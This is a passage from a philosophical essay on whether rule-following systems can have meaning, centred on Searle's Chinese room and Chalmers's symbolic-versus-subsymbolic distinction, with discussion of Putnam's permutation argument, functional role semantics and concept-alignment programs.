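Twin Earth gives believers in external content an answer to this. Oscar didn't know that water was H₂O, but on Putnam's view his word referred to H₂O anyway. Searle could object that Oscar at least knew that water was wet, while the man knows nothing about hamburgers from the symbols. But the man is only part of the robot. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he would not be guilty if the robot smashed up much of Tokyo. Fodor argued that even if a man in the skull is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, another kind might be right.

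Searle's reply is stronger if it is only about internal content, which, as Chalmers pointed out, no connection with the world could supply. But then it has no force against someone who thinks that all content is external, since on that view a connection with the world may be what gives a system content.

Chalmers allowed that if real dogs regularly caused a certain representation in a computer, the representation might fairly count as being about dogs. But that content would be external. Any internal content would have to come from the structure of the computer's internal processes.

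## How rules at a low level can leave room for meaning at a higher one

Chalmers thought that some computers have the right kind of internal structure for content and others do not, depending on the level at which they follow rules. He reached this view by comparing brains with sentences. In "The cat sat on the mat", the rules of grammar apply to words, and a reader interprets those same words. In a brain, the rules apply to atoms and neurons, but meaning belongs to thoughts, each of which involves a great many of them.

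He argues that a brain can follow rules and still mean something, because the rules operate at too low a level to prevent this. The syntax of atoms and even of neurons, he writes, seems "almost irrelevant" at the level of concepts. He compares meaning to the laws of thermodynamics, which emerge from the motions of particles.

The distinction between levels is a good reply to the argument that nothing in a system has meaning if its parts respond only to form. A printer puts dots of ink on a page by rules that take no account of a novel's plot, yet the novel still has one. But the plot didn't come from the printer's rules. Showing that low-level rules leave room for meaning is easier than showing that they produce it.

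### Tokens and representations

Chalmers distinguishes computational tokens, such as the beads on an abacus, from representations, which are anything in a system that people interpret as standing for something. A representation in this sense may or may not have a meaning of its own, because people can also interpret things that have none, such as tea leaves.

In a symbolic system, the tokens are also the basic representations. The rules of a subsymbolic system operate on tokens that are finer-grained than its representations, so nobody needs to interpret those tokens.

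The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave a classic statement of the symbolic approach in 1976. According to their "physical symbol system hypothesis", a physical system that manipulates symbols has everything that general intelligent action requires, and nothing else could have it. For them, a symbol has to stand for something, and a program cannot break it into smaller symbols. Chalmers takes his examples from the programming language LISP, in which a programmer might describe a circus like this:

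(CIRCUS (NUMBER-OF-PERFORMERS 23) (ELEPHANT CLYDE) (LOCATION BIG-TOP))

Here CLYDE stands for a particular elephant. Researchers in this tradition could disagree about which concepts are basic. Perhaps ELEPHANT, for example, is a compound of GRAY, ANIMAL and TRUNK. But GRAY stands for something too, so the smallest pieces are still representations.

Chalmers quotes a rival hypothesis from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, that the part of the mind responsible for intuition has no "complete, formal, and precise conceptual level description". On this view, a psychologist could say exactly how that part works only by describing it at a level below concepts such as "elephant". In the kind of neural network Smolensky had in mind, a pattern of activity across many units represents an elephant, and the same units help to represent other things.

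Smolensky and Chalmers describe the units a little differently. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Smolensky says the numbers in such a model correspond to "fine-grained features" below the level of the concepts people consciously use. (Connectionism is the approach that models the mind with neural networks.) Chalmers says a single unit isn't meant to carry any meaning alone. If Smolensky is right, the rules do operate on things that stand for something, though for something finer than a concept like "elephant", and Chalmers would have to explain where those smaller meanings come from.

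The distinction doesn't depend on the hardware. Neural networks usually run as programs on ordinary computers, and this doesn't make them symbolic. But a network in which one unit stands for "elephant" and another for "dog" is symbolic by Chalmers's definition, however much it looks like a brain.

Douglas Hofstadter had already criticized symbolic programs in his essay *Waking Up from the Boolean Dream*, which Chalmers quotes from a 1985 book. Hofstadter wrote that formal tokens such as "hamburger" are "in themselves empty", and that making them obey rules cannot make them denote anything in the full sense. This resembles Searle's argument, but Hofstadter concluded only that computer scientists should build something better. He wanted "active symbols" that would emerge from a great deal of small-scale activity, instead of staying inert until a program moved them around. Newell and Simon agreed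 that nothing about a symbol itself fixes what it stands for. They thought its meaning depended on how the program used it and interacted with the outside world.

Chalmers suspects that much of the appeal of Searle's argument comes from using "symbol" for both tokens and representations. The argument is that computers only manipulate symbols, and the symbols are meaningless, so computers cannot understand. In a subsymbolic system, the computer manipulates tokens, which everyone can agree are meaningless. Searle would need a further argument to show that the representations are meaningless too.

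### Exchanging an elephant and a dog

Chalmers supports the distinction by considering what would happen if someone exchanged two representations. Suppose a LISP program stores these facts:

(IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT)

(SIZE ELEPHANT 9)

(SIZE DOG 3)

To find Clyde's size, the program looks up what he is, gets ELEPHANT, looks up the size for ELEPHANT, and prints 9. If a programmer swaps ELEPHANT and DOG throughout, the program looks up the size for DOG instead and still prints 9. Chalmers concludes that the ELEPHANT symbol is a featureless chunk with an arbitrary label, and that nothing about it ties it to elephants.

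He says that the patterns in a neural network are different, and a network with only two units can illustrate this. Each animal has a size *s* and a tameness *t*. The first unit's activity is *s* + *t*, and the second's is *s* − *t*.

| Animal | Size | Tameness | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 9 | 2 | (11, 7) |
| Dog | 3 | 9 | (12, −6) |
| Cat | 1 | 8 | (9, −7) |

Neither unit stands for size. But another part of the network can recover an animal's size by multiplying each unit's activity by a weight, which is the strength of a connection, and adding the results. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the elephant's size is:

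0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 7 = 9

The same weights give 3 for the dog and 1 for the cat.

Now exchange the elephant's pattern with the dog's. With the old weights, the elephant's size comes out as 3 and the dog's as 9. New weights of 0.54 and −0.42 put this right:

Elephant: 0.54 × 12 − 0.42 × (−6) = 9

Dog: 0.54 × 11 − 0.42 × 7 = 3

But the cat still has its old pattern, and its size is now wrong:

Cat: 0.54 × 9 − 0.42 × (−7) = 7.8

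If someone refits the weights for tameness in the same way, the cat's tameness falls from 8 to less than 0.1, so the cat is nearly as big as an elephant and almost completely wild. This is what Chalmers predicts. The animals share the same units, so weights that compensate for swapping two animals interfere with the rest.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the programmer exchanged the LISP symbols everywhere, while the cat kept its old pattern. If the programmer had changed only the first line, to (IS-A CLYDE DOG), Clyde's size would have dropped to 3, and the program would have been as wrong as the network.

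A fairer test is to transform all the patterns together. For example, double every first number and reverse the sign of every second one. The elephant becomes (22, −7), the dog (24, 6) and the cat (18, 7). With weights of 0.25 and −0.5, the sizes are 9, 3 and 1 again. In general, let *p* be an animal's pattern, *w* the weights, and *M* any linear transformation that someone could undo. If every *p* becomes *Mp* and the weights become *wM*⁻¹, then:

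(*wM*⁻¹)(*Mp*) = *wp*

So every size stays the same. Even the elephant and the dog can swap patterns without harm, as long as the cat also moves, to about (7.87, 7.73).

So the pattern (11, 7) is no more tied to elephants than the label ELEPHANT is. Chalmers goes too far when he says that the specific pattern within a representation is responsible for what it represents. The relations between patterns, however, aren't arbitrary. The same is true of the relations between symbols in the LISP program, since Clyde's size depends on which symbols appear together.

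Some of these relations, however, are visible in the network's patterns but not in the labels. Dogs are more like cats than elephants in size and tameness, and the dog's pattern is close to the cat's and far from the elephant's, whereas the label DOG is no closer to CAT than to ELEPHANT.

Chalmers thinks this is why networks cope well with new cases. A wolf with a size of 4 and a tameness of 1 would produce the pattern (5, 3), and the original weights would give its size correctly even though nobody had fitted them to wolves. The program could not give a size for WOLF until someone added one. A network with more units might still work if the elephant and the dog were swapped, because it would have more weights to adjust. But those weights might then fit only the animals already in the network and give the wrong size for the wolf.

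Symbolic programs have a different kind of structure. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn say that connectionist and symbolic approaches both accept mental representations, but that only the symbolic approach is committed to a "language of thought", in which representations combine somewhat as words do. Chalmers grants that (IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT) has this structure, and that the structure carries part of its meaning. But the structure doesn't make the expression about elephants rather than apples.

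### Whether LISP symbols have parts too

A defender of symbolic programs could object that their symbols are also made of smaller things. Inside the computer, ELEPHANT might be a string of eight bits, each a 0 or a 1. The circuits operate on the bits, and no single bit stands for anything. The LISP program would then seem to be subsymbolic.

Chalmers answers that the eight bits encoding ELEPHANT act only as a block in a computation, and that a different pattern of eight would work as well. He compares them with the letters in "chair", which contribute nothing individually to the word's meaning. In a neural network, by contrast, each unit has its own effect on what happens next.

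This seems right about names, but an ordinary computer also stores numbers. It might store 6 as 110 and 7 as 111, where the digits count fours, twos and ones. An adding circuit works on the digits separately and carries from one column to the next, so each digit has its own effect. If someone swapped the codes for 6 and 7 and left the others alone, the circuit would get sums wrong, much as the network got the cat wrong. Yet few people would think a pocket calculator understands numbers any better than a LISP program understands elephants.

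Chalmers also requires that a truly subsymbolic system not be redescribable as a symbolic system at a higher level. The calculator fails this condition because we can describe it as adding 6 and 7 and displaying 13, leaving out only the details of how it adds. Chalmers says that when a low-level computation merely carries out a higher-level procedure, we should look at the higher level.

The two-unit network also fails this condition, because a symbolic program could store each animal's size and tameness as two numbers and do everything the network does. The network illustrates what happens in an exchange, but a system is truly subsymbolic only if no set of rules about elephants, sizes and so on could completely describe how it works.

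The condition must be about how a system reaches its answers, not just which answers it gives, because anyone can list a network's answers to a finite set of questions in a symbolic table. Smolensky seems to need the same distinction. In a later paper, *Subsymbolic Computation Theory for the Human Intuitive Processor*, he assumes that symbolic functions and grammars can describe, in the abstract, important functions that intuition computes. This is compatible with his earlier hypothesis if the symbolic functions specify the results, but the process that produces them still has no complete description in terms of concepts.

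Nobody knows whether the brain meets Chalmers's condition. Suppose psychologists discovered that human thought could be completely described in terms of concepts, as Newell and Simon believed. Neurons would then be in the same position as the bits in a LISP symbol, and the difference in level between neurons and concepts could no longer explain how the brain can have meaning. But people would still be able to think about elephants, so the level of the rules can't be all that matters.

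### The Chinese gym

Churchland and Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?*, claimed that Searle's argument was not aimed at neural networks, because a network doesn't work by manipulating symbols according to rules. Chalmers calls this kind of defense a fallacy. Searle was talking about computation in general, and a program that runs a network manipulates tokens like any other program.

Searle agreed that his argument covered networks. In his 1990 article, he pointed out that a machine working one step at a time can compute anything that a network computes with many units at once. The man in the room could therefore do all of a network's arithmetic by hand and still not understand Chinese.

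Chalmers could accept this. In the original story, the man handles Chinese characters, which are supposed to have meaning. If he were running a network, he would be multiplying activities by weights. Nobody claims that those numbers individually have meaning, so it would be no surprise if he found none.

Searle also devised the Chinese gym, a version of his thought experiment for networks. Many men who speak only English stand in a hall and do the work of a network's units and connections. With the right adjustments, the gym gives correct answers to questions in Chinese. None of the men knows a word of Chinese, and Searle says the system as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean.

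The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar scene in a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich. For four hours, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium do small calculations and pass the results to their neighbors. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Mickevich's protagonist concludes, as Searle would have, that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

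The Churchlands' remark that none of their neurons understands English was part of their reply to Searle's gym. They also objected that the gym was too small. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with more than 10³ connections on average. If Searle used a person for each neuron and a child to run along each connection, he would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. If a system that size copied the brain's pathways faithfully, the Churchlands expected that it would think, though they didn't consider this guaranteed.

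Searle could fairly ask why 10,000 planets full of people should understand anything if a gym full of them does not. But he asks us to imagine only the gym, and our intuitions about it may be a poor guide to something so much larger.

In *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence*, Law (1994) also objects that Searle expects more of each man than anyone expects of a neuron. She agrees that the gym understands nothing, but her reason is that it has no contact with the things its words are about. She proposes connecting the gym to the world so that objects directly cause its patterns of activity. That might give the patterns external content, but it doesn't answer Searle's question about internal content.

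Cole's conscious neurons are rather like the men in the gym. Cole adds that his neurons might all think in Chinese and still produce a person who understands English but no Chinese. So he thinks we shouldn't trust the intuitions of whoever is doing the work inside a system. This is a good reason to ignore what the men in the gym say about whether it understands, but not a reason to think that it does, because we knew from the start that Cole understood English, and we know nothing like that about the gym.

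Searle later complained that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had missed the point of the gym, which was not meant to answer the systems reply. In *The Failures of Computationalism* (1993), he fills it with messenger boys who stand for norepinephrine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. Desks stand for the receptors, and wicked witches stand for cocaine. The witches push the boys away from the desks and leave them wandering around the floor. Searle asks whether anyone really believes that the whole gym then feels a cocaine high.

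He argues, as he did with the water pipes, that reproducing the brain's formal pattern need not reproduce its causal powers. The gym example is more convincing about feelings than about meaning. Someone could be sure that the gym feels no high and still wonder whether some pattern in it is about hamburgers.

Searle then offers defenders of networks three ways to say what makes two networks the same. If they choose the computations, he thinks the Chinese room refutes them. If they choose the formal pattern, regardless of its material, he thinks the gym refutes them. If they choose physical features such as voltages, he thinks they are talking about neurobiology, not computation.

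Chalmers would choose something like the formal pattern, provided it is a pattern of causes. Searle says this is "out of the question for empirical reasons", but nobody has built such a gym, so it is hard to see what the empirical evidence could be. Harnad, responding to Searle, said he couldn't imagine how a lump of neurons could think either.

### The luminous room

The Churchlands thought that Searle was mistaking the limits of his imagination for the limits of reality. To make the point, they turned the case of the magnet in a dark room, which they called the "luminous room", into a parody of his whole argument:

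1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not sufficient for luminance.
4. Therefore, electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light.

They imagine someone making this argument soon after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The man's moving magnet does produce waves, but the room stays dark because he is moving it too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, which makes the waves too long and too weak for human eyes to detect.

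This fits the idea that low-level activity can produce something nobody would expect from looking at it. But the two rooms are not quite alike. Maxwell could have insisted that the dark room contained very feeble light, whereas the Churchlands don't say that the Chinese room contains a feeble kind of understanding. They agree with Searle that it doesn't understand Chinese, and deny only that this establishes his premise about syntax.

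Searle replied that symbols in themselves have no physical effects. He also considered whether the Churchlands might mean the physical machine, and agreed that a machine has effects, since his own computers gave off heat and a humming noise. He allowed that no logical argument rules out a computer that gives off consciousness, though he thought the idea scientifically out of the question. But the consciousness would then come from the hardware, which strong AI says doesn't matter.

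In 1993 he extended this reply to emergent properties in general. No water molecule is liquid, but the behavior of the molecules causes the water to be liquid. Likewise, neurons can cause a brain to be conscious although no neuron is conscious. According to strong AI, however, understanding consists in running the right program, rather than being caused by it. Searle therefore rejects the comparison.

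In the Churchlands' example, however, light consists of electromagnetic waves rather than being a by-product of them, and this was true before anybody could see how. So strong AI's claim that understanding consists in running the right program does not undermine their analogy. Searle's point that abstract symbols have no effects is stronger, but a running machine also has the pattern of causes that Chalmers describes, which, unlike its heat and humming, can be the same in different materials.

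### Where the meaning might come from

Even if a system that follows rules at a low level can have meaning at a higher one, many such systems have none. The molecules in a hurricane obey the laws of physics, and the hurricane has a complicated structure that no single molecule has, but it isn't about anything, and a greater difference in size between the molecules and the hurricane wouldn't change that.

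Besides appealing to distance, Chalmers suggests that a network's patterns may carry content because they are so rich, and because their structure can reflect what they represent, as when similar animals are represented by similar patterns. But newspaper photographs have these features too. The dots in a photograph of an elephant mean nothing separately, each dot contributes something to the picture, and another photograph of an elephant from the same angle would look much the same. The photograph may be of an elephant because an elephant stood in front of the camera, but that is external content, and nobody thinks the newspaper has internal content.

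The Churchlands admit that nobody knows how the brain manages meaning. They point out that the question isn't only about language, since a coyote takes a small mound of fresh dirt as a sign that a gopher is around. They expect a theory of meaning will have to wait until scientists know more about how neurons handle sensory signals, and about memory, learning and emotion.

Patterns in a brain do things, unlike those in a photograph. The thought of a gopher may lead to the thought of lunch, and then to digging. Perhaps a pattern gets its meaning partly from what it leads to. But symbols in a LISP program also lead to other symbols. Chalmers proposed replacing Searle's premise with the claim that rules at one level never give meaning at that same level. If a pattern can get meaning from what it leads to, he needs to explain why a symbol can't.

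## Whether rules at one level can give meaning at that same level

After rejecting the exclusion claim, Chalmers looked for a weaker principle that would explain why Searle's premise sounds right without implying that brains have no meaning. He suggested the same-level claim, that syntax at any level is "never sufficient for semantic content at the same level."

The claim fits the cases that make Searle's premise attractive. A student can learn which words in a sentence are nouns and which are verbs without learning what any of them mean. In both this case and the Chinese room, the rules apply to the same things that are supposed to have meaning.

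Chalmers treats the claim as equivalent to "Manipulation of atomic tokens is never sufficient to endow these tokens with meaning." An atomic token is one the rules handle as a single unit, as a LISP program handles the symbol ELEPHANT.

The two versions are not quite equivalent, though, because rules might give meaning to a group of tokens, or to the way they interact, without giving any to a single token. It isn't obvious whether that meaning would be at the same level as the rules or at a higher one.

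The claim about levels can be written in symbols. Let *S*ₙ be any syntactic property at level *n*, and let *C*ₙ*x* mean that *x* has internal content at level *n*. Then:

¬∃*n* ∃*S*ₙ □∀*x* (*S*ₙ*x* → *C*ₙ*x*)

The claim is that no syntactic property at any level guarantees content at that same level. This could be true even if the pattern of activity in a brain's neurons guaranteed the content of its thoughts, because neurons and thoughts are at different levels.

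Chalmers infers that if the claim is correct, the symbols in a LISP program have no true meaning, only what observers give them. This doesn't follow from the claim alone, which says only that the rules aren't enough to give the symbols meaning. Chalmers also has to assume that nothing else inside the computer could supply it. Searle, for example, could allow that a LISP program would have meaningful states if it ran on something with the causal powers of a brain.

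### Other ways to weaken Searle's premise

The weakest version of Searle's premise is that not every syntax is enough for meaning, which nobody disputes.

A more interesting version of the claim is that nobody could deduce a system's meaning from its syntax. Even if this is true, the meaning might still arise from the syntax. In Shaffer's imaginary world, for example, people who didn't know about the extra law of nature could study a system's syntax forever without working out that it had any meaning.

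Another version is that syntax never determines which meaning a symbol has. Someone who believed this could accept that the rules make a symbol mean something, but deny that they make it mean "elephant" rather than "dog".

How the brain bears on each of these claims depends on how much we assume about it. Chalmers argued that the brain follows rules and has internal content. He also used his thought experiment about replacing neurons to argue that the brain's causal pattern is enough for that content. The table is based on the assumption that this pattern counts as syntax and lies below the level of concepts.

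| Claim | If the brain follows rules and has content | If its pattern of causes is also enough for its content |
|---|---|---|
| Not every syntax is enough for meaning | Survives | Survives |
| Nobody can deduce meaning from syntax | Survives | May survive |
| Same-level claim | Survives | Survives |
| Syntax never settles which meaning a token has | Survives | False for internal content |
| Insufficiency claim | Survives | False |
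| Exclusion claim | False | False |

The claim about deduction may survive, but not if functionalists are right to define beliefs by their causal roles. In that case, someone who knew enough about a brain's pattern could work out what its owner believed.

The brain doesn't refute the same-level claim, but this gives the claim little support, since Chalmers designed it to exclude the brain. He calls it a conjecture and says he isn't necessarily endorsing the argument against symbolic programs. His main reason for taking the claim seriously is that an atomic token has no internal structure that could tie it to one thing more than another, but Hilary Putnam had a stronger argument.

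### Putnam's permutation argument

In his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam argued that the truth of our sentences doesn't determine what our words refer to. He swapped the things that words refer to, then reinterpreted the rest of the language so that the same sentences stayed true.

Suppose the world contains only a dog, a cat and a mouse. The dog barks and chases the cat, and the cat chases the mouse. A simple language has a name for each animal, the words "barks" and "chases", and logical words such as "not" and "every". Here are two ways to interpret it:

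| Word | Ordinary reading | Shuffled reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | The dog | The cat |
| "Tom" | The cat | The mouse |
| "Pip" | The mouse | The dog |
| "barks" | Applies to the dog | Applies to the cat |
| "chases" | Relates dog to cat and cat to mouse | Relates cat to mouse and mouse to dog |

On the ordinary reading, "Rex chases Tom" is true because the dog chases the cat. On the shuffled reading, "Rex" names the cat, "Tom" names the mouse, and "chases" relates the cat to the mouse, so the sentence is still true. "Pip barks" is false on both readings. On the shuffled reading, "Pip" names the dog, but "barks" applies only to the cat.

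The same method works for any number of objects. Let π be a permutation, which is a rule that sends each object to an object, with no two going to the same place. If a name referred to *x*, let it now refer to π(*x*). If *R* is a relation such as chasing, replace it with a new relation *R′*, defined so that:

*R′*(π(*x*), π(*y*)) if and only if *R*(*x*, *y*)

Every simple sentence then keeps its truth value. So do sentences with "something" and "everything", because the shuffled reading covers exactly the same objects.

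A program that worked with these sentences would do equally well on either reading. If it derived "Rex chases something" from "Rex chases Tom", it would be deriving a truth from a truth on both readings. No rule for deriving one sentence from another could determine whether "Rex" refers to the dog or the cat.

This fills a gap in Searle's example of the man who reads the Chinese symbols as chess moves. Searle only asserted that other readings would fit the rulebook, whereas Putnam showed how to construct one, however complicated the sentences are. But Putnam's method only reassigns words among the things the language was already about, so it can't turn a conversation about hamburgers into a game of chess.

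Putnam extended the argument to all possible worlds. He showed that someone could know in which of them each sentence is true and still not know what its words refer to.

One objection is that "Tom" refers to the cat because the cat causes people to use the name. Putnam replied that we can reinterpret the word "causes" too. Many philosophers think this misses the point, because the cat itself is supposed to fix the reference, not anything people say about it. They may be right, but a causal connection to a cat isn't a rule for manipulating tokens, so it would not refute the same-level claim.

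Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, thinks causal links are not enough to give a word its meaning. A speaker's use of "gold" is causally linked to jewelers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as to the metal. Müller takes Putnam's later work to show that the speaker's desire to refer to the metal must pick out the right link. But a desire to refer to gold is already about gold, so we would still need to explain how the desire got its content.

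### Whether the argument reaches internal content

Putnam's argument is about reference, whereas Chalmers's claim is about internal content. Because of cases like Twin Earth, most people who believe in internal content accept that reference depends partly on a person's surroundings, so they can agree that nothing inside the system determines whether "Rex" refers to the dog or the cat.

The argument also applies to people. If a woman's beliefs are sentences in her head, somebody could reassign what their words refer to without changing which sentences are true. If this proved that her thoughts had no internal content, brains wouldn't have any either, which neither Searle nor Chalmers would accept.

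The shuffle also doesn't change how the words are related to each other. On both readings, "Rex" names the only thing that "barks" applies to, and "Pip" names something that "chases" nothing. If a symbol's content is its place in this structure, its content stays the same when its reference changes.

Still, many people want internal content to do more than this. When the woman thinks about a dog, it seems to her that she is thinking about a dog, not just about something with a certain place in a structure. Putnam's argument makes it hard to see how rules could give her thought that content.

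### Meaning from interactions

Functional role semantics is the theory that a state's meaning consists in how it interacts with other states of the system. For example, the belief that it is raining might get its meaning from how it tends to follow certain perceptions and, together with a wish to stay dry, lead to a decision to take an umbrella.

The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure held a similar view about words. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) report in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* that he thought "mutton" gets its meaning partly from related words. It doesn't cover living sheep or the meat of pigs, because English has "sheep" and "pork" for those. If "mutton" disappeared, the related words would take over its meaning.

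Logical words provide perhaps the best case against the same-level claim. Suppose a system handles the mark ∧ by these rules:

From *A* and *B*, infer *A* ∧ *B*.

From *A* ∧ *B*, infer *A*.

From *A* ∧ *B*, infer *B*.

Anything that uses a mark in this way seems to mean "and" by it, whatever the mark looks like. The rules apply to the mark itself, so this would be meaning at the same level as the rules. Putnam's shuffle doesn't affect this meaning, because his method doesn't reinterpret the logical words.

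Not every set of rules produces a meaning. In 1960, the philosopher Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", with rules that let people infer "*A* tonk *B*" from *A*, and *B* from "*A* tonk *B*". Together, these rules let people infer any statement from any other, such as "the moon is made of cheese" from "grass is green". But the same-level claim is that rules are never enough, so a single set of rules that does produce a meaning would refute it.

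Searle could object to the word "infer", because people who infer something accept it as true, while a machine only writes one string of marks after another. If nothing the machine writes counts as an assertion, the rules for ∧ are just instructions for copying. The objection is reasonable, but it shifts the question to what makes something an assertion. Functional role semantics can offer an answer to that too. Perhaps a string counts as one of the system's beliefs if it guides what the system does.

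A more basic worry is that a role might not be a meaning. A bishop in chess gets its role entirely from the rules for moving it, which are at the level of the pieces, but a bishop isn't about anything. Searle would say that symbols in a computer are like this, and Chalmers expects him to argue that a relation between two meaningless tokens cannot give either a meaning.

Chalmers nevertheless thinks functional role semantics is the "most promising" reply for defenders of symbolic programs. He concedes that it may be too strict to require a representation's own parts to carry its content. It might be enough for the content to come from somewhere in the system. A single token would then have no content of its own, but the system would still have internal content because the interactions all take place inside it.

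Chalmers suggests that it might then be more logical to ascribe the content to the patterns of interaction than to single tokens. These patterns have plenty of internal structure, much like patterns of activity in a neural network. Newell and Simon would have to give up the idea that an atomic symbol stands for something by itself, but Chalmers thinks moving closer to connectionism might not be bad for them.

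Suppose this suggestion is right, and the interactions among LISP symbols do produce content. If that content is at the same level as the symbols, the same-level claim is false. If it is at a higher level, the claim may be true, but symbolic programs can then have meaning in the same way as neural networks. So the claim counts against symbolic programs, as Chalmers wanted, only if functional role semantics is wrong about them, and he hasn't shown that it is.

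### Rapaport's syntactic semantics

Rapaport rejects the same-level claim more directly. He thinks semantics is a kind of syntax. In Rapaport's terms, syntax is about relations among the members of one set, such as words, and semantics is about relations between two sets, such as words and their meanings. His theory has three parts:

1. A thinker has direct access only to internal representatives of things, not to the things themselves.
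2. Words and the representatives of what they mean are therefore marks in a single internal system, so the relations between them are syntactic.
3. A thinker understands one set of marks by relating it to another, and must understand some set directly, just by manipulating its marks.

For example, some neuron firings in a woman's brain might represent the word "tree", and others might represent what trees look like. The connection between them is semantic, because it relates a word to its meaning. Rapaport says the connection is also syntactic, because both sets of firings are in the same brain.

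He also considers the words "lawyer" and "attorney". Someone could explain why these are synonyms by saying they have the same meaning. But she could also observe, without mentioning what they mean, that either word can replace the other in ordinary sentences.

Ford objected that combining words and meanings into one set gives up what is distinctive about syntax, which is that its rules are supposed to be independent of meaning. Ford thought Rapaport had added rules that use the meanings. Rapaport replied that he had added no rules and that only our way of looking at the same connections had changed.

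That seems a fair reply as long as the system handles every mark by its form. It could link the word "tree" to a stored image without knowing what either was for. However, this doesn't explain what makes the image an image of a tree.

Ford made a similar point by comparing the man in the Chinese room with Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood. She learned the word "water" when she felt water on one hand while her teacher spelled the word into the other. The man in the room cannot learn this way, because he receives only Chinese symbols. Rapaport answered that the room should have other inputs too, as in the robot reply, so that the Chinese character for "tree" could arrive at the same time as a picture of a tree.

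According to Ford, Rapaport had tacitly assumed meaningful experience, which Searle thought computers lacked. Rapaport replied that pictures are also symbols that people have to interpret. For example, a well-known puzzle picture looks like scattered black and white patches until the viewer recognizes a Dalmatian. On his view, an experience becomes meaningful only when a thinker connects it with other marks in her mind, and the process has to begin with uninterpreted marks.

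Rapaport is probably right that understanding can't always depend on some earlier understanding, or it would never begin. But it might begin with something other than syntax, such as conscious experience or, as Searle thought, the brain's causal powers. Rapaport considers Searle's answer empty, since Searle identifies these powers only as the ones that produce understanding. That is a good criticism of Searle, but Rapaport still needs a reason to think that manipulating marks can produce understanding.

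Rapaport adds that people and computers are "in the same boat" because neither can step outside its own representations to check them against the world. On this view, if people understand anything, internal relations must be enough. But a system can have a connection with the world without being able to check it. A child's thoughts about water may depend on her past contact with water even if she can't compare them with the water itself.

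### Fodor's language of thought

The same-level claim would also apply to Fodor's theory that people think in an inner language. According to Fodor, thinking is computation on structured representations built from atomic concepts that people are born with. The rules of thought therefore operate on the same items that have meaning. If the same-level claim is true, those rules cannot give the concepts their meaning.

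Fodor could accept this, because he thought concepts got their meaning from causal connections with the world, not from computation. The claim would be a problem for him only if he needed concepts to have internal content, and he eventually decided that psychology could do without it.

Müller argues that any theory of this kind requires some meaning to be innate. If thinking requires symbols that already have meaning, a child can't use thinking to give them their first meanings. If the mind starts with meaningless symbols, Müller doesn't think it could ever make them meaningful, because it would first have to want to refer to something. He points out that even the man in the Chinese room has an advantage over a real computer, which wants nothing, because the man knows that Chinese is a language and might want to learn it.

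The argument about meaningful symbols is convincing but incomplete, because being born with a symbol doesn't explain what makes it about elephants. The argument about meaningless symbols assumes that nothing can acquire meaning without first wanting to. But a plant turns toward the light without wanting to, and perhaps a brain's states can also come to stand for things unintentionally. Millikan and Dretske tried to explain how this could happen.

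### Matching concepts by their relations

If a symbol's meaning depends on its relations to the rest of the system, people with different beliefs may seem unable to share any concepts. Goldstone and Rogosky imagine that John thinks mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan knows they grow from spores. Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that if meaning depends on the whole system, John and Joan could not both have the concept of a mushroom. According to Fodor, calling their concepts similar doesn't help, because we would have to explain the similarity by pointing to some beliefs that they literally share.

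Goldstone and Rogosky replied that two concepts can correspond without being identical, and wrote a program called ABSURDIST to find the correspondences. They suggested asking someone who speaks English and German to rate how similar a cat, a dog, a lion, a shark and a tortoise are to one another, and then to do the same for the German words. The program could match "cat" with "Katze" from these two sets of ratings alone.

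The program gives every possible pair a score between 0 and 1, starting near 0.5. Suppose it is considering whether *q* in one system matches *x* in the other. If *r* might match *y*, that pair supports the match by an amount proportional to:

e^(−|*D*(*q*, *r*) − *D*(*x*, *y*)|) × *C*(*r*, *y*)

Here *D* is the distance between two items in the same system, and *C* is the current score for matching *r* with *y*. So matching "cat" with "Katze" raises the score for matching "dog" with "Hund" if "cat" is about as far from "dog" in English as "Katze" is from "Hund" in German. Competing matches lower each other's scores, since each word should normally have only one partner.

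Goldstone and Rogosky tested the program on random points in a plane instead of real concepts. They copied each set of points, moved the copies slightly, and had the program match them with the originals, running each test 1,000 times. With 0.3 percent noise added this way, the program matched every point correctly in less than half of the runs with three points, 74 percent of those with five, and 92 percent of those with fifteen. Larger sets were easier to match because each point had more relations to distinguish it.

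With 0.6 percent noise, the program matched all fifteen points in 17 percent of its attempts, while a random guess would succeed about once in 1.3 trillion tries. But the 17 percent rate suggests that the method is fragile, because two people's ideas about animals probably differ by much more than 0.6 percent. The program also used only similarity, while people's concepts are related in many other ways. Feng, Goldstone and Menkov (2005), in *A graph matching algorithm and its application to conceptual system translation*, extended the program to handle several kinds of relation at once.

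In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019), Roads and Love applied the idea to learning. They proposed that children could learn what some words refer to without being told, by matching relations among words to relations among the things they see.

### Translating between text embeddings

More recent experiments use text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a computer model assigns to pieces of text. A model gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, but two models may give the same text completely different lists.

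In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system called vec2vec to translate one model's embeddings into another's without showing it the same text embedded by both models. For most of their tests, they gave it one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other model's embeddings of a million different passages.

They trained it to produce translations that looked like the second model's own embeddings, to return an embedding nearly unchanged after translating it there and back, and to preserve the relations between pairs of embeddings. In one test, the system's accuracy fell from 91 percent to about zero when they dropped either of the last two requirements.

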